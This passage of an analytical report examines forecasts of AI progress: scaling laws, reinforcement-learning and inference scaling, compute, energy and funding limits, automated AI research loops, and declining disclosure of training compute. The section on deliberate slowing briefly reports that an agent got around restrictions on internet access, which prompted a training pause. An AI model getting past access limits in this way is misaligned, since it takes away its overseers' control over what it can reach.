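Here c is the score from guessing, a is the range above it, l0 is the loss at which a model covers half that range, b sets the steepness, and σ is again the logistic function. Before any adjustment for guessing, equal drops in loss add equal amounts to the log-odds of success. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) instead puts the logarithm of compute inside the logistic function, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the log-odds.

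These two links imply very different growth in the time horizon. In METR's method, equal gains in the log odds multiply the horizon by equal factors. The table shows the horizon as a multiple of its starting value, assuming that compute grows fourfold a year and that the horizon quadruples in the first year under both links.

| Year | Ability follows loss | Ability follows the logarithm of compute |
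|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 30 | 64 |
| 5 | 112 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 565 | 1,048,576 |

If ability follows loss, the horizon can never exceed about 1,300 times its starting value, because the loss can't fall below E. If ability instead follows the logarithm of compute, the horizon grows exponentially for as long as compute does. Both cases are compatible with the same law for loss, and their forecasts take three years to differ by a factor of two. A factor of two is roughly the size of METR's errors for the strongest models.

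History looks more like the right-hand column. *METR Time Horizons* cites research by Whitfill and colleagues that found compute and time horizons both growing three- to fourfold a year. Horizons later began growing faster, without a matching speed-up in compute. The relationship between compute and ability therefore held for several years, then changed around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning.

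Compute may also stop growing fourfold a year, because that growth depends mainly on money, chips and electricity. If developers run out of fresh text, the data term in the loss formula, B/D^β, stops shrinking however large the model becomes. For a model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, adding unlimited parameters would remove only 37 percent of the reducible loss with the original constants and 52 percent with the refitted ones.

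### From loss to test scores

Under controlled conditions, loss can predict test results very well. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared small models trained on repeated text with others trained on paraphrased text. The paper plotted test performance against loss, and all the models fell on a single curve. Models with the same loss therefore did about equally well on the tests, whichever kind of text they were trained on.

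Pretraining loss and compute predict task performance less well when models differ more. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) collects cases in which models with identical pretraining loss performed quite differently on tasks. Machine translation quality can even get worse while the loss improves. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points to large differences in reasoning and instruction following among models trained with similar compute, partly because developers choose different data and post-training methods. It therefore estimates the score a developer could attain with a given compute budget instead of the average score.

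A more fundamental objection is that some abilities seem to appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent" for abilities that were absent in small models but present in large ones. If loss falls smoothly while abilities jump, a forecaster who could predict loss perfectly could still miss the important changes.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps come from how the tests are scored. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^10, which rises from about 0.1 to 3 to 35 percent as p rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent. A test that accepts only perfect answers shows almost no progress and then a jump, even though accuracy per digit improved steadily. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the three researchers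 as arguing that linear or continuous measures show smooth and predictable change.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on versions of models saved at different points in training. It used two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, and replaced the share of correct answers with two continuous measures, including the probability the model gave the right answer. Performance still began to improve only after the loss dropped below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that jumps persist in tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script.

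By late 2026 neither side had completely won the argument. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during single training runs. Jumps can be hard to forecast under either explanation, because a smooth measure helps only if someone is already tracking it, and a threshold in loss is hard to locate until a model has crossed it.

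Researchers try to get around this by finding ways to measure weak models on hard tests. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The small models attempted each problem many times, which can reveal success rates too low to show up in one attempt. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate. The forecasts were good for five of six difficulty groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" also describes a task on which earlier models had got worse with size, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

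*Hinted Scaling Laws* gives models hints of varying size, so that small models score above chance on questions they couldn't otherwise answer. It then fits one S-shaped formula to compute and hint size together. Marin predicts scores on MMLU, HumanEval and a set of school mathematics problems from compute in two steps. *Item Response Scaling Laws* warns that the S-shaped step in such methods is sensitive to the settings of the fitting program. These methods forecast scores on short, self-contained questions, so using them to predict performance on METR's longest tasks, let alone a month of work, requires extrapolating to a different kind of task as well as to more compute.

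### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining laws don't cover reinforcement learning, the source of much of the progress since 2024. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out what they call the first large-scale systematic study of how it scales, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They fitted the curve

R = R0 + (A - R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

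where R is the share of problems the model solves, R0 is the share it solved at the start and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling (unrelated to the A in the formula for loss), Cmid is the compute that yields half the total gain, and B is the steepness. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is a logistic curve. In one comparison the best recipe had a B of about 2, which means that a ninefold increase in compute takes a model from 10 to 90 percent of its total gain. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for this stage on o3 as on o1, so a company expanding at that pace could use up most of a recipe's S-curve in a single generation of models.

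The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Three runs of the same recipe, ScaleRL, gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. But the researchers measured success on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from the collection the model trained on, so the forecast covers only familiar kinds of problems.

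The ceilings are not fixed. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the last step of the network raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Longer reasoning raised it too, and a larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Better pretraining can also allow further gains after those from reinforcement learning level off. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning, and that the ceiling could be predicted from that loss, although only its smallest models had trained for long enough to show one.

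As with METR's chart, it is hard to identify a ceiling from these data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, and on average both explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the data used to fit them. The plateau usually appears only at compute budgets that most researchers can't afford. Extrapolations up to twice the compute in the fitted data were highly reliable in mathematics and less so in coding and planning. A company planning a tenfold increase would have to extrapolate well beyond that range.

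### Compute at the time of use

Extra compute at the time of use can allow longer reasoning or several attempts at the same task. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) provides a neutral baseline for measuring the gains, based on the Elo ratings used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If one copy of a model makes ten times as many independent attempts as another, the odds are ten to one that it makes the best attempt. Repeated attempts therefore add exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in compute, whatever the task. An agent that gains less than this by working longer would do better to make several separate attempts, provided someone can recognise the best result.

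In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord argued that this kind of compute had become the main source of further gains and that it was expensive. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on the AIME mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in compute at the time of use raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent, about half as much, so matching the larger gain would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 showed a similar trend, with the score rising from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord combined this with earlier research on pretraining and estimated that a gain as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

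Ord attributes the rapid progress up to 2025 partly to how little developers had been spending on reinforcement learning. If it costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total training bill by only about 9 percent. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Material from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before cheap gains from reinforcement learning ran out. Developers would then depend on longer reasoning, which they must pay for each time someone uses the model. In the abstract of his preprint, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, he likewise expects most further gains from reinforcement learning to raise deployment costs by orders of magnitude.

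Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer outputs account for much of the benefit, but disputes both the 10,000-fold figure and the claim that the cost will last. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, and Ord read the slopes from a handful of points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, a widely used older method, although this was measured at much smaller budgets than OpenAI's. The cost of reaching any given level of ability also falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27 percent in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold.

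Ryan Greenblatt raised a different objection in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Suppose a model costs $10 to run on a task that would cost $100 in human labour, and its successor costs $100 to run on a task that would cost $1,000. Spending has risen tenfold, but the AI still costs a tenth as much as a person, and the same step could happen again. If the successor cost $500 to run on the larger task, the AI's cost would have risen from 10 to 50 percent of the human cost, leaving little room for another such increase. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first, sustainable kind, though he illustrated the point with invented data.

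Ord's arithmetic about training budgets is sound whatever the exact slope, because no company can keep multiplying its largest expense by ten. His forecast of a slowdown looks weaker. He assumed that progress from pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's perplexity figures show continued improvement, and the ECI record rose faster after GPT-5 than before. We can't infer from these later gains how well reinforcement learning scales, because developers also built larger models and improved their methods. OpenAI could largely settle how well it scales by publishing the missing numbers on its charts.

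### Steady or diminishing returns

Optimists point to a power law in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent, with no sign of the law failing over many orders of magnitude. Pessimists can cite the same law, because each cut takes ten times as much compute as the last and removes less loss. With the original Chinchilla constants, after a tenfold increase in compute, the next unit of compute reduces loss by only a fourteenth as much as before.

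*The Scaling Paradox* bases its pessimistic case on the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, whose exponent for compute is only 0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. That figure is so high partly because the formula has no floor below which loss cannot fall. Under either set of later constants, Chinchilla's total loss cannot be halved, but halving the reducible loss, the part above the floor, takes 49 to 88 times the compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before, roughly enough to halve the reducible loss each time.

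Whether that was a good return depends on what lower loss is worth. Spending has sharply diminishing returns when measured by loss, but the research that *METR Time Horizons* cites implies roughly constant returns when measured by time horizon, because horizons grew about as fast as compute. Ord accepts that real-world benefits may grow much faster than technical measures of quality, and sees this as a reason companies keep paying.

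Under both readings, steady progress requires compute to keep multiplying. If horizons grow in proportion to compute and compute grows fourfold a year, horizons double every six months. If compute growth slowed to 50 percent a year and methods stopped improving, the doubling time would lengthen to about 20 months under the same scaling law.

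## Whether compute, data, money and research effort can keep growing

If language models' abilities depend on chips, electricity, money and data, progress will slow when the supply of these inputs grows more slowly. Forecasters can then look for the inflection point in that supply.

Slower growth in the inputs doesn't necessarily produce a ceiling. If a model's time horizon grows in proportion to compute, slower exponential growth in compute only lengthens the horizon's doubling time. If companies added the same amount of compute every year, the horizon would gain the same number of hours each year. Without better methods, the horizon would level off only when compute stopped growing.

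### Chips, data centres and electricity

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier models is growing fivefold a year. The table compares this with Epoch AI's estimates for some of what a large training run needs.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in frontier training runs | 5 times | 5.2 months |
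| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Electric power of the largest data centre | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4 times | 2 years |

Training compute's yearly growth factor has been twice that of chip sales. Longer training runs account for a factor of 1.4 a year, and the remaining factor of about 1.4 must have come mostly from using a larger share of the world's chips to train a single model. Neither the length of training runs nor that share can keep growing for long.

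Training runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90 percent interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, either in larger data centres or in several linked ones.

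The leading laboratories can also still grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Most AI compute is outside these laboratories, and Anthropic and OpenAI have used their rapidly growing revenue and funding to expand their compute faster than the world total. Epoch AI expects this to continue through 2026, but it thinks the top laboratories could hold a much larger share within a few years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production.

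Growth in chip production has already slowed. The computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips ship in large numbers.

Data centres have not yet shown the same slowdown. Epoch AI measures their size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, and the record size rose from about 80,000 in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. It has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the nine-month doubling that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found for earlier systems.

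According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a data center's electric power has doubled every ten months, so computing power per watt must have improved by about 40 percent a year. Even with that improvement, the largest site's power demand would rise tenfold in less than three years, for example from one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, to ten. Splitting a training run between several sites makes it easier to find the electricity but does not reduce the total needed.

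### Money

Epoch AI found that most of the growth in training compute since 2010 has come from higher spending, with better hardware playing a smaller part. Annual capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion. If it doubled four more times, it would reach about $16 trillion, more than a tenth of the world's present economic output. Spending could therefore slow within a few years even if more chips still made models better.

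AI companies' revenue covers only part of their spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this revenue has roughly tripled each year, with Anthropic's growing faster. If spending also tripled each year, the price of compute would have to fall 40 percent a year for compute to grow fivefold. Investors currently cover most of the shortfall, so the nearest financial limit may be their confidence, which they could lose in a few months, well before any physical shortage of chips or power.

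Revenue from better AI could also pay for more compute. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human professional. The chip could earn $20 or even $200 an hour, so trillions of dollars would be spent on making more. This argument depends on AI that can replace the whole worker. In OpenAI's and Google's internal results, models reliably complete tasks of only about 10 to 15 minutes, which suggests that current systems are well short of that.

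### Data

There is no reliable estimate of how fast data is growing. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what the laboratories spend on it. The supply of human text grows slowly, but developers now produce much of their training data themselves.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how developers can generate training data for mathematics. An AI writes many problems and solutions, a program checks them, and the developer trains the next model on those that pass. Developers also build simulated environments for reinforcement learning. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way in four hours, by playing against itself.

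Both techniques need an easy way to check results, which does not exist for a five-year business plan. Current models also need far more examples than people do, and according to Transformer, changing that will probably require a new approach to learning.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is progress in data. Other researchers they cite conclude that better algorithms mostly help models learn more from existing data, which would prevent a shortage. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pretraining text more carefully is probably a one-time gain, whereas developers can keep producing tasks for reinforcement learning, perhaps with AI's help. A data shortage would therefore probably appear first in work that is hard to check. METR's chart relies mainly on programs to score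 the answers, so it could keep rising while progress on other work stalled.

### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to put a number on the effect. Becker works at METR. The paper treats the 50% time horizon as a function of A·C, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so a method that halves the compute needed counts the same as twice the compute. Better methods come from experiments:

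dA/dt ∝ A^(1-β)·E^λ

Here E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much faster research goes with more of it, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. When compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles at a growth rate λ/β times that of E. If training and experiments each take a constant share of compute, the result is

growth of horizon = ε·(1 + λ/β)·growth of compute

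where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. Larger training runs and better methods would therefore contribute about equally, and a compute slowdown would reduce both contributions. Outsiders often miss this effect because they see only the final runs. In 2024 those took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, by one estimate, and experiments took the rest.

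If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the growth rate of the horizon would fall by 43 percent, so a seven-month doubling time would become about twelve months.

To test the formula, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes from two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family were trained in nearly the same way, so they differed mainly in compute. On logarithmic axes, the horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and the slope was similar in both families. A shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after correcting for how efficiently each model's compute was divided between model size and training text. The line flattened slightly at the top, and the researchers do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

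One forecast was based on OpenAI's spending plans as reported in September 2025, which implied that compute growth would slow around 2028. The projected date for a one-month horizon at 50 percent success moved from 2029 to 2033, and the date at 80 percent success moved seven years later than on the old trend. Delays are larger for longer and more reliable work because more of the required doublings happen after the slowdown. For example, if the doubling time went from 7 to 14 months, a milestone four doublings past the slowdown would arrive 28 months late, and one eight doublings past it would arrive 56 months late.

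If the flattening at the top of the test data is real, the delays would be longer, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

The forecast assumes that the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth stays where it was from 2018 to 2025. That ratio has already risen, because horizon growth sped up after 2024 and compute growth did not. The forecast could still be right about the proportional effect of a compute slowdown. If horizons double every four months while compute grows fivefold a year, the same formula gives a doubling time of seven months when compute grows 2.5-fold a year. That would return horizon growth to its pace before 2024.

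The paper's other large assumption is that research depends only on compute, not on the number or quality of researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff to the formula, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. They did not model a workforce of AI researchers that grows as AI improves. They acknowledge that their assumption rules out runaway progress from software alone, so the forecast holds only until such progress begins.

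### When AI supplies the research effort

Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, but companies cannot hire at that pace forever. They can run more copies of an AI researcher on the chips they already own, and each better model makes every copy more useful. AI progress would then add to the research effort that drives further progress. Growth could continue without more chips or people only if each gain in AI speeds up research by more than it makes the next gain harder to find.

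Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and after 12 months they find methods that let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the larger workforce achieves the next in nine months and the one after that in just under seven. If each takes three times as much work, the next two take 18 and 27 months. If each takes exactly twice as much work, every doubling takes 12 months and growth is exponential.

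Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether such a loop could keep accelerating, even with limited hardware. In its illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as much research, so the outcome depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

In the faster version of the example, the doubling times add up to 48 months, and the formula gives infinite progress at that point. Real laboratories couldn't keep to that schedule, because by the thirteenth doubling researchers would have less than two weeks to design, train and deploy a better system, and large training runs now take months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the general point that growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the time per pass through the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero.

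### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues, several of them economists, express the condition as a product of three numbers:

a·b·c > 1

The number a is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. They set it at 1 because both had been roughly tripling each year. To convert algorithmic efficiency into capability on the ECI, they set c at 6.5, which means a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. The number b is the proportional increase in research effort from using a model that scores one ECI point higher. With these values, the loop sustains itself only if b is more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

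Nobody has measured b directly. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain, which is 9 percent per point when compounded over 16 points.

At 9 percent, a one-point gain from outside the loop would eventually lead to another 0.56 points, which would lead to another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. AI's help would more than double the effect of growing compute and staff, but it couldn't replace that growth, so progress would still slow if compute and staff grew more slowly.

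Even 9 percent is probably too high. The fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, according to the paper, and research requires compute for experiments as well as human labour. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by only about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point, which is a fifth of the threshold. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. On the same assumption, a twofold gain would put the figure at a tenth of the threshold.

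In a guest post at Noahpinion, Naam also estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He calls the calibration tentative and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Part of his case is that research has grown much less than AI activity. At OpenAI, tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. On those figures, each doubling of tokens per researcher came with about 7 percent more experiments per researcher.

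Counting experiments may understate AI's contribution, because if chips limit how many experiments a laboratory can run, AI could still help by choosing better ones. But such a laboratory still needs more chips to go much faster, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

In a second post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam questions whether large numbers of AI researchers would help as much as some models assume. In one such model, from a 2026 paper, doubling the research workforce raises the rate of software improvement 2.6-fold. The experiments Naam reviews suggest that each tenfold increase in the number of agents working on a hard problem adds a constant gain at best, and often less. OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in 88 hours. Naam replies to this apparent counterexample that the number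 of agents doesn't show how much the additional ones contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the attempt with a hundred or a thousand agents.

The calibration also depends on figures that only the companies know. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves range from about threefold to tenfold a year. With the tenfold figure and the same growth in research effort, *a* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent. The generous estimate of 9 percent would then exceed it, but the estimate of 3 percent still would not.

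The loop is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a test of research decisions at Anthropic, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, which strongly suggests that it finds AI labour useful. But that growth also means that research effort has been increasing faster than the calibration assumes. If progress did not speed up to match, the return on research effort, a, is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

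A loop strong enough to sustain itself for a while could still produce an S-curve. If a training run uses half its compute on each of two necessary steps, and AI cuts the compute for one of them a thousandfold, the run still needs about half its original compute. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could improve the other step too. Hardware also limits gains, since a program that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast.

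Some methods work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which ability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability, but raising it from 10 to 100 adds nothing until the company has more compute. Automated researchers might then find many improvements that the company couldn't yet use.

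METR's assessment of Anthropic and the work of Garicano and Imas on the rising cost of progress approach the same question with other evidence.

### Deliberate slowing

Companies and governments can also slow progress on purpose, which would flatten the curve even without a technical ceiling. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, acknowledges that a market leader has an obvious interest in such a pause but considers Anthropic's leaders sincere.

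The public curve shows no clear effect so far from OpenAI's pauses in training, although longer pauses could change that. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of lost progress come to about half a point, too little to see on the chart. By November Epoch AI was testing a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had set a record above the earlier trend.

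Opposition to data centres acts more slowly, by limiting compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance, and $85 billion worth of projects cancelled over three years. That is small next to annual spending of nearly $1 trillion, but cancelling a few of the largest sites could matter more than their share of spending.

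The inputs to training can keep growing during a pause. If a company stops training for six months while the compute available to it keeps growing fivefold a year, its next training run can be more than twice as large as the one it postponed. Progress could then be faster than before the pause until it caught up with the earlier trend. If models had reached a technical ceiling, the extra compute would bring little or no improvement.

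## What laboratories do not disclose about training

Anyone who forecasts AI progress from its inputs needs to know how much compute and data went into each model. Developers of the strongest models used to publish these figures, but most now keep them secret. Outsiders therefore estimate them from indirect evidence, and the least certain estimates may be wrong by a factor of thirty.

### How disclosure shrank

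OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), the amount of training text (300 billion tokens) and the training compute (about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP). In 2022 Google published the same information about PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, along with the number of chips and how efficiently they ran.

OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023, when it withheld all of these details from its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety. Two months later, Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2. Some developers of open models continued to publish such details. Meta disclosed the parameter count, training tokens and compute of its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and DeepSeek did much the same for DeepSeek-V3.

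Research on methods has also become harder to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required more approvals before publication.

Academic researchers compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the least transparent topics. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle.

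The drop overstates how much companies changed, because the 2025 edition used new criteria and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The earlier rise may also overstate the change, because in 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which brought out information the companies had never published. But some of the decline was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed a training run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but it gave no such figure a year later.

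In September 2026, Epoch AI's website still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest would have exceeded 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either the list was out of date, or the biggest runs had been missing from the public record for over a year.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

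The simplest way to estimate training compute is the 6·N·D rule from the scaling laws, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For GPT-3 the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly OpenAI's own figure.

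Many newer models use only part of their network for each token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters and 18 times as much with all of them. An outsider who knows only a model's total size can therefore overestimate its training compute by more than a factor of ten.

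Another method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the utilisation, the share of top speed that the chips achieve in practice. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for V3's pretraining. At the chip's top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The estimate from parameters and tokens is 35 percent of that total, which implies a utilisation of 35 percent.

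When a company publishes neither parameter nor token counts, outsiders have to guess its chip utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. For this stage, they assume 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix.

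Chip-hours can be estimated from a run's cost if the price of a chip-hour is known. In January 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If the run cost $40 million at $4 per chip-hour, with 30 percent utilisation, it used about 10^25 FLOP. If it cost $80 million at $2 per chip-hour, with 50 percent utilisation and faster low-precision arithmetic, it used about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. His statement is consistent with both estimates, which differ by a factor of 13.

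Outsiders can use the speed at which a model answers to estimate an upper limit on its size. To generate a token, chips normally have to read every active parameter from memory. Eight Nvidia H100 chips can together read about 27 trillion bytes a second, so if each parameter takes one byte, a model that produces 100 tokens a second on them can have at most about 270 billion active parameters. The limit is higher if the company uses more chips, or if it has a small model draft several tokens that the large model then checks in one pass. If each pass produces three tokens, the limit on the same eight chips rises to about 800 billion. Even a good estimate of a model's size doesn't show how many tokens it was trained on.

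Prices are an even weaker guide because profit margins change. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers cost Anthropic 88 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 15 cents a year later. Anyone who used the old margin to estimate the cost of running Claude from its 2026 price would have overestimated it sixfold. Todd's price-based estimate of Mythos Preview's size has the same weakness.

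A company's total stock of chips limits the size of its training runs. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. If all of them worked on one model for 90 days at 35 percent utilisation, they would perform about 4.6 × 10^27 operations. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing estimates of total compute for five leading developers, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Readers cannot work out the size of a company's actual training runs from these totals, because each run may have used only a fraction of the chips.

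Epoch AI's database, described in *Data on AI Models*, grades its compute estimates as accurate to within a factor of about 3, 10 or 30. If training compute grows fivefold a year, those factors correspond to 8, 17 and 25 months of growth. An estimate in the weakest grade could place a model two years ahead of or behind its true position on the compute trend.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI has not published how much training compute it used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, or GPT-5, released that August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less. A forecaster would have expected GPT-5 to be OpenAI's largest training run by far, because each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 had used far more compute than the one before.

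The explanation is post-training, the stages after pretraining, which include reinforcement learning. Until 2024, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, reasoning techniques then allowed the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's example, a model that once required $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. The saving depends on the benchmark, and the estimate was based on limited data.

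OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough suitable training data, and was under pressure from competitors such as Anthropic to release something soon.

OpenAI's projected spending on all research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. A forecaster who saw only the final training runs would instead conclude that OpenAI had cut back. It is also unclear what counts as part of a training run. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, analysts have to decide whether to include the large model's training in the smaller model's total.

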